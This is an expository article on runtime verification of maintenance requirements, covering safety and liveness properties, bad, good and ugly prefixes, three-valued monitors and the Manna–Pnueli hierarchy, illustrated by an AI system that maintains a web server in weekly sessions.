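# Finite bad prefixes of safety properties and whether indefinite maintenance can be certified

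## What it means to keep something true, and to grade that work

A maintenance requirement is a requirement that some condition stay true over time, such as a bridge staying passable or a website staying reachable. Unlike the work of producing a result, such as building the bridge, the work of maintaining it is never finished. Computer scientists have studied such requirements since the 1970s, first for programs that run without a planned end and later for software agents that act on their own. The same requirements now apply to AI systems that look after software. Judging how well these systems do it is difficult because any record of their work is finite, while the requirement has no end.

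### A server and its weekly caretaker

Suppose a company runs one web server and wants it up at all times. Every Monday morning the company starts an AI system, gives it access to the server for at most two hours, and then closes the session. During the session the AI system can read the logs, install updates, delete old files and change settings. For at least 166 hours of the week, the server runs without the AI system.

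One such session is an *episode*, a stretch of work with a start, an end and a limited budget, in this case time. The episode's *exit state* is the state it leaves the server in. A server can be up when the episode ends and still be in a poor exit state, for instance with a disk that will be full by Thursday.

Suppose also that a small program outside the server takes a snapshot every minute, recording whether the server answers requests, how full its disk is and which software versions it runs. Each snapshot is a state, and the sequence of states is a *trace*. A week yields a trace of 10,080 states, 120 of them from the episode. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, also treats traces as words in which each letter lists the basic statements that hold at that step. Such a word may be finite or infinite. A log file is always finite,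 but the requirement is about the server's whole behaviour from now on, which the infinite trace represents.

A *property*, in the technical sense, is a set of infinite traces that meet some requirement. Any single trace is either in the set or outside it. "Nine out of ten servers like this one stay up" is not a property, because it concerns many traces at once.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, is a compact way to write properties. Two of its operators matter most here. G (for "globally") means *always*, so G up is true of a trace if the server is up in every state. A single down state makes it false, however late it occurs. F (for "finally") means *eventually*, so F backup is true if the server completes a full backup in some state, with no deadline. Either operator can be defined using the other and "not". For example,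 G up is equivalent to "not F down", and Bollig writes "no error ever occurs" as "not F error". Researchers also commonly use temporal logic to set tasks for learning agents, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes; a formula is either true or false of each run of the agent.

A requirement of the form G p, where p is a condition that one can check in a single state, is an *invariance property*. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) gives an early example. One program puts messages into a buffer with room for b messages, and another takes them out. The number of messages in the buffer must always stay between 0 and b, so that the first program never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. Both programs loop forever, so there is no last step after which one could check the whole run.

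The same paper introduced a distinction that the field still uses. In Lamport's informal wording, a *safety* property states that something will not happen, and a *liveness* property states that something must happen. His example of a safety property is that a program with correct input does not stop with a wrong output, and his example of a liveness property is that the program stops. G up is a safety property because it states that an outage will not happen, and F backup is a liveness property. The distinction does not depend on danger, so "the page background is always blue" is a safety property, while "the emergency cooling eventually starts" is a liveness property.

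The distinction between safety and liveness stayed informal for some years. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) dates the rigorous definition of safety to Lamport's own work of 1984 and that of liveness to a 1985 paper by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider. The exact treatment uses two kinds of finite prefix of a trace. A bad prefix guarantees that the property is violated whatever comes after, and a good prefix guarantees that it is satisfied.

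### Goals that end and goals that do not

Temporal logic describes what a trace must look like, but not what an agent should do to produce it. Researchers who program software agents have worked on that problem. Much of their work concerns "belief-desire-intention" agents, which store beliefs about their surroundings and choose plans from a library to pursue their goals.

Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, divide the goals of such agents into two main types. An agent adopts an *achievement goal* to bring about some state and drops the goal once the state holds. "Install this month's security update" is an achievement goal. With a *maintenance goal* the agent tries to keep a state true indefinitely, and "keep the server up" is one of these. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, draws the same line under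 other names. His "transient goals" can be set aside on completion, whereas "invariant goals", such as never letting a bank balance go negative, are never complete and always in force. He adds that an agent needs both, since invariant goals prevent bad outcomes without ensuring progress. (A car that never leaves the garage collides with nothing.)

The two can also conflict. If the security update needs a restart, installing it takes the server down for a minute and violates G up. Skipping it keeps the server up today but may make a worse outage more likely in the spring. Harland and colleagues suggest that an agent that can foresee such a conflict should suspend or abort the achievement goal rather than knowingly let the maintained condition fail. That is a sensible default, but for the server it only postpones the problem, because the update is part of keeping the server up later.

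In the notation of Harland and colleagues, an agent with a maintenance goal maintains a condition from the moment a certain context holds until either a "success condition" or a "failure condition" becomes true. They point out that "success" has an odd meaning here, since it means only that the goal has lost its purpose, as when the company closes its website, and not that the agent has accomplished anything. Until then, even an agent with a perfect history has only avoided failing so far.

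Maintenance is either reactive or proactive. *Reactive* maintenance restores the condition after it has failed, as when an agent restarts a crashed server. *Proactive* maintenance prevents the failure, as when an agent clears a disk before it fills up. Harland and colleagues, building on a 2006 paper by Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, describe a cycle that starts with the agent monitoring the condition. If the agent finds the condition false, it adopts a recovery goal. If a look-ahead procedure predicts that the condition will become false, the agent adopts a preventive goal. Both are ordinary achievement goals, and when one succeeds the agent returns to monitoring. A maintenance goal thus produces a series of small tasks that each end, though the series may continue indefinitely.

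Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, describe maintenance goals as safety properties that an agent ought to preserve, and observe that almost all belief-desire-intention platforms of the time handled only reactive maintenance. Reactive maintenance starts recovery after the failure, when the trace already contains a down state. An agent can therefore meet every requirement of reactive maintenance, restarting the server within seconds each time, and still violate G up on the first crash.

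The usual remedy is to react to a milder condition that arises before the one that matters, but this can use more energy than prediction does. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation of a Mars rover on a 20 by 20 grid, with a charging depot in the centre and a 40-unit battery that lost one unit per move. The reactive versions of the rover had to keep the charge above 20, roughly what the trip home from the farthest corner takes. The proactive versions only had to keep it above the number of moves home from the rover's current position. All versions reached all their targets, but with the same planning method, the proactive rover used less battery on average over 100 runs.

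The AI system can do little reactive maintenance on the company's server. If the server crashes on Monday afternoon, the system won't discover this until almost a week later. It must either do its maintenance in advance, looking ahead at least to the following Monday, or leave something behind that reacts in its absence, such as a script that restarts the server after a crash. Harland and colleagues warn that look-ahead is generally not fully reliable and covers only a limited time, which is a fairly strong concern for a system that has to look a week ahead.

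### Why the work comes in episodes

Part of the reason the company does not leave the AI system running all the time is technical. A language model works within a context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as explaining that an agent has to split a long job into separate sessions and starts each one with no memory of the earlier ones. The engineer Osmani adds in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (word fragments) fills up, and that a model's performance declines well before the window is full.

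These limits change over time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers added resets to the software around it. The same post warns that such workarounds rest on assumptions about what a model cannot do, which become outdated as models improve. The technical case for short sessions may well weaken as a result.

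Drexler (2019) made an older argument for bounded work that does not depend on memory. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent with its own aims. A glossary entry on the forum LessWrong describes such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translation, which takes in one text and produces another. He linked the dangerous sub-goals of self-preservation and resource acquisition to final goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future, and argued that a system optimised for episodic tasks with a bounded time horizon need not have such open-ended goals.

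"Keep the server up, always" looks very much like a goal about the indefinite future. Weekly episodes allow an AI system to maintain the server without any one run having that goal. But bounded episodes suit this work less well than they suit translation, because a reader can judge a translation as soon as it is finished, while most of the value of Monday's work on the server comes in the days after the episode ends. Whether a series of bounded episodes keeps the server up indefinitely depends on an induction in which each episode must leave the server in a state good enough for the next one to start from.

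### Three meanings of "certify"

On Monday evening somebody at the company, or another program, has to grade the episode. The grader has the log of those two hours and could wait a week or a year for more snapshots. But G up covers every future state, so however long the grader waits, the log will never cover the whole requirement. Whether the grader can certify that the AI system is keeping the server up depends on what "certify" means, and it could mean at least three things.

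Grading may mean giving a verdict on one record. A *monitor* does this by reading a trace state by state and outputting "violated", "satisfied" or, when the observations so far leave the matter open, "undecided". Bollig's monitors have the same three outputs. If a monitor for G up reads a year of snapshots that all show the server up, and has no other information about the server, it still outputs "undecided". This kind of verdict assumes very little, chiefly that the record is accurate. Even that assumption can fail, since a record with one snapshot a minute may miss a twenty-second outage.

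"Certify" may also mean to guarantee something about a system. The guarantee then covers every infinite trace allowed by a model of the server and its caretaker. *Model checking* is the standard automatic method. It can verify G up, which makes it much stronger than a monitor, but the result holds for the real server only as far as the model fits it. Bollig distinguishes white-box systems, for which the model accurately reflects the implementation, from black-box systems, for which no reliable model exists and one can only watch. A server with simple, well-documented software may be close to a white-box system, while an AI system that decides afresh each Monday what to change is much closer to a black-box one.

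It may instead mean a probability. Sifakis, writing about autonomous systems in general, says that safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, and that AI components cannot currently reach it. That is one failure in roughly 11,400 years. If the rate λ stays constant, the probability of no failure during t hours is e^(−λt), or about 99.99 per cent for one year. This probability tends to zero as t grows, so over an endless future even a server this reliable fails at some point with probability one. A probability claim therefore needs a *horizon*, a stated length of future time that it covers, and a reason to think that the rate will stay at its measured value.

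## How a finite record refutes "always" and cannot confirm it

A single down snapshot permanently refutes G up, but no finite number of up snapshots can confirm it. This follows from the definitions of the two kinds of finite prefix, which also determine which other requirements a finite record can confirm.

### Bad prefixes and good prefixes

Let Σ be the set of possible states, and let a property L be a set of infinite traces over Σ. For a finite trace x and an infinite trace y, xy is x followed by y. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010; journal version 2001) defines a *bad prefix* for L as a finite trace x such that xy is outside L for every infinite trace y. A *good prefix* is a finite trace x such that xy is in L for every y. Many finite traces are neither, because some of their infinite continuations are in L and others are not.

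The trace "up, up, down" is a bad prefix for G up. So is every longer trace that begins with it, because no later state can undo the outage.

L is a *safety property* if every infinite trace outside L begins with a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, explain this as a condition on the "bad thing" that must not happen. The bad thing must be irremediable, meaning that no continuation can put the trace right, and it must happen at an identifiable point. Beyond that it can be anything, and it need not be visible in a single state. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a property that contains just two traces, one all zeros and the other all ones. A trace becomes bad at the first change of digit, even though neither digit is wrong in itself. "The server's software version never changes" works the same way.

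The opposite class is the *co-safety* properties, or guarantee properties, where every trace in L begins with a good prefix. F backup is an example. Bauer (2010) points out in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* that the bad prefixes of a property are exactly the good prefixes of its complement. The trace "up, up, down" therefore refutes "the server is always up" and confirms "the server is down at some point".

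### Why G up has no good prefix

Suppose that the server can be down, so that Σ contains a state d in which "up" is false. Then:

1. Take any finite trace x, and let y be the infinite trace that repeats d forever.
2. The trace xy contains a down state, so it lies outside G up.
3. Therefore x is not a good prefix, and since x could be any finite trace, G up has no good prefix.

The same three-line argument works for any condition p that can fail. It uses no information about x, so it applies equally to an empty record, a week of 10,080 snapshots and ten years of about 5.3 million. The record therefore does not exclude an outage, though an outage may still be unlikely.

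The argument assumes that a state without "up" is possible. If no such state were possible, every trace would satisfy G up, and even the empty record would confirm it. Similarly, a monitor must treat every continuation as possible unless it has a model of the system, in which case it can ignore continuations that are impossible in the model. Bollig gives a small example in which a monitor with a model confirms that no error will ever occur.

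### Running a monitor state by state

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's LTL3, a three-valued version of linear temporal logic (LTL, the logic of G and F), defines the monitor's three verdicts exactly. Given a formula and a finite trace x, the verdict is "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of x satisfies the formula, "violated" if every one violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) argue that "undecided" is best understood as the absence of a truth value, not as a third one. The server's whole future either satisfies G up or does not, but the record so far is too short to determine which. "Satisfied" and "violated" are permanent, because adding states to x can only remove possible continuations.

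One way to compute the verdicts is *formula progression*. After each state, the monitor rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace must still satisfy. The rules are short:

- A condition on the current state, such as "up", becomes true or false.
- X φ, which means "φ holds from the next state on", becomes φ.
- G φ becomes "φ rewritten, and G φ".
- F φ becomes "φ rewritten, or F φ".

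The table applies these rules to a five-minute trace with one backup and one outage.

| Minute | Snapshot | Rest of G up | Verdict | Rest of F backup | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | G up | undecided | F backup | undecided |
| 2 | up, backup completes | G up | undecided | true | satisfied |
| 3 | up | G up | undecided | true | satisfied |
| 4 | down | false | violated | true | satisfied |
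| 5 | up | false | violated | true | satisfied |

In each of the first three minutes, the rewriting gives "true, and G up", which simplifies to G up, the formula that the monitor started with, so even a year of perfect snapshots would leave the verdict at "undecided". In minute 4 the rewriting gives "false, and G up", which simplifies to false, and the restart in minute 5 cannot change that result.

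The simplification step is harder than it looks in the table. The formula "X a, or X not-a" is true of every trace, so the LTL3 verdict is "satisfied" before the monitor has read anything. A program that only simplifies "true, and ..." and "false, or ..." won't reach that verdict until it has read one state. Amjad and colleagues prove that a finite trace settles a formula exactly when the rewritten formula is true of all traces or false of all traces. Progression therefore gives the right verdict as soon as the trace settles the formula, provided that the simplifier recognises every such rewritten formula. Recognising them can take a lot of computation, and the rewritten formulas can grow exponentially.

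### What the earliest possible alarm costs

A monitor for G up needs only two states, one for "no outage yet" and one for "violated". Monitors for other safety properties can need many more. Kupferman and Vardi studied *tight* automata, which recognise every bad prefix and so allow an alarm as early as possible. For an LTL formula of length n, such an automaton may need 2^(2^O(n)) states. They also prove that some formulas need at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)), so no construction can always avoid doubly exponential growth.

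The cost arises because a violation can become inevitable before it takes place. An adaptation of their example shows how. Suppose that at every step the server either restarts or runs one of n types of job, and that the step right after the first restart must be a job of a type that has never run before. If all n types have already run when the restart comes, the next step is bound to break the rule. To raise the alarm at the restart, the monitor must keep track of which types have run, and there are 2^n sets of types. If each type is itself a string of n binary digits, there are 2^n types and 2^(2^n) sets of them. Even n = 5 gives about 4.3 billion sets, and Kupferman and Vardi show that a formula of length proportional to n² can express a requirement of this kind. A program can store only the current set instead of listing them all in advance, but at one bit per type that still takes 2^n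 bits.

The automaton can be much smaller if it is allowed to detect violations slightly later. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton *fine* if it recognises at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, though perhaps not the shortest. For the safety formulas that people naturally write, they construct a fine automaton whose size is only singly exponential in the length of the formula, which is no worse than the automata used in ordinary model checking.

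Their construction relies on *informative* prefixes, which in their phrase tell the whole story of the violation. Consider the formula G (up, or (X q and X not-q)). The second alternative can never hold, because it requires the next state to both have q and lack it, so the formula is equivalent to G up. A single down state is a bad prefix for either version. It is informative for G up, since anyone can check it against the formula and see the violation, but not for the longer version, where one still has to notice that the second alternative is a contradiction. An informative prefix for the longer version needs at least one more state, which shows whether q is true or false there.

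Kupferman and Vardi make this exact by attaching obligations to the positions of the trace. The first position must satisfy the negation of the whole formula. Each obligation is either checked on the current state or split into smaller ones, some of which may pass to the next position. The prefix is informative if the obligations can be handled so that none remain after the last state. Checking a prefix takes time proportional to its length times the length of the formula.

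They call a formula *intentionally safe* if all its bad prefixes are informative, as with G up. It is *accidentally safe* if some bad prefixes are not informative but every violating trace has an informative prefix. It is *pathologically safe* if some violating trace has no informative prefix. Their example of a pathologically safe formula is a long one that amounts to "always q, or always r" but includes clauses about the long-run behavior of p that no finite trace can refute. They expect such formulas to be rare and consider them needlessly complicated.

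Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* that a monitor for an intentionally safe formula does not need the automaton. It can evaluate the formula directly on the record, again in time proportional to the length of the record multiplied by that of the formula. The paper also uses an older result that every safety property expressible in LTL is equivalent to a formula G ψ, where ψ refers only to the present and the past. Any safety requirement in this logic can therefore be written as "always, the history so far is acceptable". The computation needed for an early alarm depends on how one writes the requirement, and for a plain one like G up it is negligible.

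### Treating the record as if it were complete

A finite record can also satisfy G up if we change what the formula means. LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, evaluates formulas as though nothing came after the trace, so G up is true if "up" holds in every state of the trace. If all 120 snapshots from Monday's episode show the server up, they satisfy G up in LTLf.

That correctly answers whether the server was up in every snapshot, but the company wanted to know whether it stays up. Amjad and colleagues object to using LTLf for monitoring because it treats the record as the entire run, when the record is only a finite piece of a run that continues. The verdict is therefore not permanent, and the same formula can be true on Monday evening and false on Tuesday. LTLf also gives the end of the record a meaning it should not have. Under Brunello and colleagues' definitions, X up is false in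 the last state because there is no next state. G (X up) is therefore false on every finite trace, even if the server is up in every state, unless X is replaced with a weaker "next" operator that counts as true at the end.

LTLf is the right tool for requirements on episodes that end, such as "During the session, the AI system never deletes customer data." When the session ends, its trace is complete, and a complete and accurate log can confirm that the system met the requirement.

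RV-LTL, a four-valued logic from the same three researchers who devised LTL3, combines both readings. It gives the LTL3 verdict if there is one, and otherwise gives the finite-trace answer, qualified as "presumably true" or "presumably false". For G up, any record without an outage gets "presumably true", whether it covers one snapshot or ten years. The label therefore does not measure confidence, and for this formula it contains no more information than "undecided".

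For some other formulas, the presumption is misleading. Amjad and colleagues describe a light that alternates between on and off, and a requirement that it be on infinitely often. RV-LTL's verdict is "presumably true" if the record stops while the light is on and "presumably false" if it stops one state later, even though the light's pattern never changes.

### The same asymmetry as geometry

Topology, which studies nearness without depending on exact lengths, gives a more general account. We can define the distance between two different traces as 2^(−n), where n is the number of states they share before they first differ, so traces that agree for longer are closer together.

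A set of traces is *open* if, for every trace in it, all sufficiently close traces are in it too. Traces are sufficiently close when they share a sufficiently long prefix, so a set is open exactly when every trace in it begins with a good prefix. The open sets are therefore the co-safety properties. A set is *closed* if its complement is open, so the closed sets are the safety properties.

G up is closed but not open. Suppose the server is up forever in one trace, and a second trace is identical for the first week and then has an outage. The two traces are 2^(−10,080) apart, and postponing the outage makes this distance as small as one likes. Every neighborhood of the first trace therefore contains traces with an outage. The same holds for every trace that satisfies G up.

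Amjad and colleagues prove that a monitor reaches a verdict from a finite record of every infinite trace, whether the trace satisfies the property or violates it, exactly when the property is both safety and co-safety. In topological terms, the set of traces that satisfy the property must be both closed and open.

Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that no finite trace can rule out, so every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property. Topologically, it is a *dense* set, one that comes arbitrarily close to every trace. Their best-known result is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the server stays up until a backup completes, and a backup does complete" combines the safety property that no outage comes before the backup completes with the liveness property that the backup eventually completes.

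To prove this for a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L consist of all traces except those in S but not in P. Then P is the intersection of S and L. L is also a liveness property. If it were not, some finite trace would have all its continuations outside L, and hence in S but not in P. Removing those continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S as the smallest.

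In this split, a finite record refutes P exactly when it refutes S, and any violation of P that no finite record can reveal is a violation of L. Alpern and Schneider also prove that, given at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, but that split would not help a monitor because no finite trace refutes either property.

Amjad and colleagues rebuilt this theory from a single notion, the *definitive prefix*, which is a trace that already settles membership in a property. They proved that a property's infinite traces determine its definitive prefixes and vice versa, so LTL and LTL3 are two presentations of the same logic. They also corrected Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's claim that LTL3 cannot be defined step by step from the parts of a formula. On the empty trace, "F a" and "F not-a" are both undecided, as are "F b" and "F not-c". But "F a,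 or F not-a" is already satisfied, while "F b, or F not-c" is undecided, so no rule that combines only the verdicts can get both cases right. Amjad and colleagues succeed by combining the sets of traces that settle each part.

They also give new proofs of the decomposition theorem and of the correctness of formula progression. They formalised all their results in more than 2,900 lines for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They define the *guarantee kernel* of a property as the set of its traces that some finite record can confirm. For G up that set is empty, because whatever has happened so far, the trace can still violate G up later. This makes G up a *morbidity* property as well as a safety property.

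### Safety properties that a record can confirm

If p can fail, a finite record can refute G p but never confirm it. People sometimes say the same of all safety properties, but it is not true in general. The definition of a safety property requires every violation to have a finite refutation, and it does not cover confirmation.

"The server is up in each of the next ten states" is a safety property, since any record with a down state among the ten is a bad prefix. Ten up states in a row are a good prefix. The property is both closed and open, so we can decide whether it holds after at most ten states, but it doesn't cover the eleventh.

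A finite record can either refute or confirm the requirement "the server is up until the company releases it". The server must be up in every state up to and including the one in which the company announces that it no longer needs the server, or forever if no announcement comes. A down state before the announcement refutes the requirement. The trace "up, up, up and released" confirms it, because nothing that happens afterwards matters. The announcement acts like the "success condition" that Harland and colleagues attach to a maintenance goal, which ends the goal by removing its purpose. If the company never releases the server and the server never fails, the requirement holds, but the monitor never reaches a verdict.

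For a real server, the version with a release is usually closer to what the owner means. Alpern and Schneider represent a run that stops as an infinite run that repeats the final state forever. Under that convention, a server violates a literal G up if its owner ever switches it off.

### Why G up still counts as monitorable

G up is monitorable in the standard sense, even though no finite record can confirm it. Bauer calls a property monitorable if every finite trace has some finite extension that is a good or a bad prefix. Any trace without an outage can be extended with a down state, which makes it a bad prefix, so G up meets this definition.

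Every safety property is monitorable in this sense, by an argument that Bollig spells out. If all continuations of a finite trace x satisfy the property, x is already a good prefix. If some continuation violates it, then by the definition of safety that continuation has a bad prefix, which the monitor can reach after reading finitely many states. Monitorability therefore guarantees that a verdict always remains possible, but not that one will arrive. For G up, the only possible verdict is "violated", so the monitor never reaches a verdict on exactly those traces in which the server stays up forever.

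Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, observe that monitorability has no generally accepted definition, and suggest asking what each monitor guarantees. They require every monitor to be *sound*, meaning that it never gives a wrong verdict. A *violation-complete* monitor detects every violation, and a *satisfaction-complete* one detects every case in which the property holds. A monitor for G up can be sound and violation-complete, but it cannot also be satisfaction-complete.

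Which properties a monitor can decide depends on whether traces are assumed to be infinite. Suppose a trace may stop, and a monitor must also give verdicts on stopped traces. The empty trace then either has the property or lacks it, so a monitor that detects all satisfactions and all violations must give its verdict before it has read anything. Verdicts are permanent, so it gives the same verdict on every trace. Only two properties therefore have a sound and fully complete monitor, the one that contains every trace and the one that contains none. Even "up in each of the next ten states" has no such monitor, because it was decidable only on the assumption that ten more states would come.

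Some maintenance requirements fail even Bauer's undemanding test. One is "every outage is eventually repaired", because any finite record has some continuation that satisfies the requirement and another that violates it.

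## Recovery, long-run averages, deadlines and time windows

Most companies can tolerate an occasional outage as long as it gets repaired, so they need only a weaker property than G up, namely that every outage eventually ends. In temporal logic this is G (down → F up), where the arrow means "if ..., then ...". Since the server is always either up or down, the formula is equivalent to G F up, "the server is up infinitely often". This is because a server that is up infinitely often ends every outage, while one that is up only finitely often eventually stays down forever.

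A monitor can detect a violation of G up, but it can reach no verdict on this weaker requirement, G F up. Any finite trace x can be extended to satisfy G F up, by keeping the server up forever after x, or to violate it, by keeping the server down forever. So x is neither a good prefix nor a bad one, whether it contains no outages or ends three weeks into one. Amjad and colleagues use the same pair of continuations for "every request is eventually acknowledged".

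### Ugly prefixes

A finite trace with no down states also leaves G up undecided, but a single down state would violate that property. No finite trace can decide G F up. An *ugly prefix* of a property is a finite trace that has no good or bad extension, so a monitor that has read it outputs "undecided" forever. Even the empty trace is therefore ugly for G F up, while "up, up" is undecided but not ugly for G up, because a down state could still follow. Peled and Havelund note in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability* that every finite extension of an ugly prefix is also ugly.

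Some properties have ugly prefixes only along certain paths. Bauer gives the formula "a, and from the next step on, b infinitely often". The monitor reports a violation at once if the first state lacks a, but will never report anything if the first state has a.

Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, propose monitoring such formulas anyway and stopping the monitor as soon as no verdict is reachable. A program can find those points by searching the monitor's states. Their example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. Memory and computing power may be scarce on such a machine, and a monitor that can no longer reach a verdict wastes both.

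A property without ugly prefixes counts as monitorable, but a monitor may still be unable to check part of it. For example, the requirement "the server never loses customer data, and every outage eventually ends" has no ugly prefixes, because any record can continue with a loss of data, which would be a violation. The clause about data therefore makes the whole requirement monitorable, even though no outage, however long, will ever cause a verdict.

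### Settling down and averaging out

During a migration to new hardware, the company may accept outages as long as they eventually stop. This requirement is F G up, "from some point on, always up". It is stronger than G F up, since a server that alternates between up and down forever satisfies G F up but violates F G up. No finite trace x can establish or rule out F G up, because the server could stay up forever after x, which satisfies it, or stay down forever, which violates it.

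Another common requirement is that the server be up 99.9 per cent of the time in the long run. Let a(n) be the fraction of the first n snapshots that show the server up. This fraction may not approach a limit. For example, if the server alternates between up and down periods, each ten times as long as the one before, a(n) keeps swinging between high and low values. A strict reading therefore requires that, for every ε > 0, a(n) eventually stays above 0.999 − ε.

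Suppose x has m snapshots. If the server is up forever afterwards, a(n) is at least (n − m)/n, which tends to 1. If it is down forever, a(n) is at most m/n, which tends to 0. Even ten years of uninterrupted outage would not refute a claim about the long-run average, because 9,990 years of perfect service, a long but finite time, would bring the average back to 99.9 per cent.

For all these requirements, replacing any finite beginning of a trace with another does not change whether the trace satisfies the requirement. Whenever a requirement has this property, and some traces satisfy it while others violate it, every finite record is ugly. This is because appending a satisfying trace to the record gives a trace that satisfies the requirement, and appending a violating one gives a trace that violates it.

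### The Manna and Pnueli hierarchy

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) classifies properties of infinite traces by how many of a trace's finite prefixes must be acceptable. The acceptable prefixes are those in a chosen set Φ of finite traces.

| Class | Prefixes that must lie in Φ | Example | Φ in the example | What a finite record can do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
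| Safety | all | G up | traces without an outage | refute |
| Guarantee | at least one | F backup | traces that end with a completed backup | confirm |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | G F up | traces that end in an up state | neither |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | F G up | traces that end in an up state | neither |

Recurrence and persistence are complements, just as safety and guarantee are. "The server is up infinitely often" fails exactly when "from some point on, the server is always down" holds. Manna and Pnueli apologise in the paper for changing the names so often. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, calls recurrence properties *response* properties, which is now the more usual term.

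The higher classes contain the lower ones. For example, G up is also a recurrence property. If infinitely many prefixes of a trace contain no outage, then no prefix contains one, because every prefix is part of a longer outage-free prefix. F backup is a recurrence property too, because if one prefix contains a completed backup, all longer prefixes do, and so infinitely many do.

Manna's course slides list two further classes. *Obligation* properties combine safety and guarantee properties with "and" and "or", as in "the server is always up, or a backup eventually completes". *Reactivity* properties combine recurrence and persistence properties. Amjad and colleagues prove that obligation properties never have ugly prefixes, so ugly prefixes first appear among recurrence and persistence properties.

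The long-run average requirement is more complex still. For one fixed margin ε, "a(n) stays above 0.999 − ε from some point on" is a persistence property, but the strict reading requires this for infinitely many margins at once. Manna and Pnueli's classes correspond to the two lowest levels of the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets by topological complexity, and the strict requirement belongs to the third. The looser requirement that the running average reach 99.9 per cent infinitely often is a recurrence property.

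### Renewal: valid again after every repair

Recurrence suits repeated repair because it allows bad periods as long as the trace keeps returning to an acceptable point. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied this pattern in computer security in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. In their setting a run may stop, so a property also classifies finite traces as valid or invalid. They call a property a *renewal property* if an infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid.

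Their model case is a sequence of database transactions. In the middle of a transfer, money has left one account but not yet reached the other, so the trace is invalid. It becomes valid again when the transfer completes. For a single server, we can call a finite trace valid if it does not end during an outage. Each repair makes the trace valid again, so an infinite trace has infinitely many valid prefixes unless an outage lasts forever.

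Ligatti and colleagues wanted to enforce such properties as well as observe them. A monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Their stronger monitor, an *edit automaton*, can withhold the program's actions until they form a valid sequence, while the program continues as if they had taken effect. This lets the monitor enforce every renewal property, provided that the empty trace is valid and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite trace is valid.

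The company could use the same method on its AI system. A gatekeeper program would collect the system's changes to the server's configuration and apply them only as a complete, consistent set, so that a half-finished change never reaches the live server. It could not suppress a crash, though. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, distinguish actions that a monitor can both insert and suppress, only insert, only suppress, or only observe. The gatekeeper can only observe a crash, but it may be able to insert a restart afterwards.

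The pattern is also more complicated with more than one server. Suppose server A fails, then B fails, then A comes back and fails again, then B does the same, and so on forever. Every outage ends, but after the first failure the two servers are never up at the same time. If "valid" means that nothing is broken, only the stretch before the first failure is valid, so "every outage eventually ends" is not a renewal property for this pair. Ligatti and colleagues make this point with programs that open and close overlapping resources.

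Khoury and Hallé nevertheless state that the renewal properties are the same as the response properties. Manna's slides also show that joining two response properties with "and" gives another response property, so "A is up infinitely often, and so is B" is one. The two results are compatible because Manna and Pnueli allow any choice of Φ. In this example, Φ can be the set of finite traces that end with B up and in which A has been up at some point since the previous time B was up. These prefixes recur forever, but A may be down when they end. An inspector who waits for a moment when everything works could therefore wait forever, even though every fault is repaired.

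### Deadlines

The difficulty comes from the word "eventually", which server owners rarely mean literally. They usually want repairs within a limited time. *Metric temporal logic* adds time bounds to the operators, so that F[0,5] up means "up at some moment between now and five minutes from now". The requirement G (down → F[0,5] up) then means that whenever the server is down, it is up again within five minutes.

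The deadline requirement is a safety property. With one snapshot a minute, six down snapshots in a row form a bad prefix, because a system that is down at every snapshot from minute 0 to minute 5 has missed the deadline. The monitor only has to count consecutive down snapshots. It still can't confirm the requirement, since six down snapshots in a row could always follow.

Requiring recovery within a deadline is stronger than requiring only recovery. If a server's outages last one minute, then two, then three, and so on, it recovers every time but eventually misses any fixed deadline. Bollig describes the same difference in fault diagnosis, using a system where an observer always learns of an error eventually, but with no upper limit on the delay.

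Bollig also points out that some monitors change their state only when a new event arrives, so they cannot react when none does. If the server writes its own log and crashes without a final entry, the five minutes pass without a verdict. The monitor needs its own timer or a regular signal from outside. The company's minute-by-minute snapshots provide such a signal, since the program that takes them does not run on the server.

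The same kind of rule is also useful outside server systems. *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a rule that a human must review every flagged item within 30 minutes. If the rule is broken, a monitor can return the part of the record that breaks it for a second party to inspect.

### Fixed end dates

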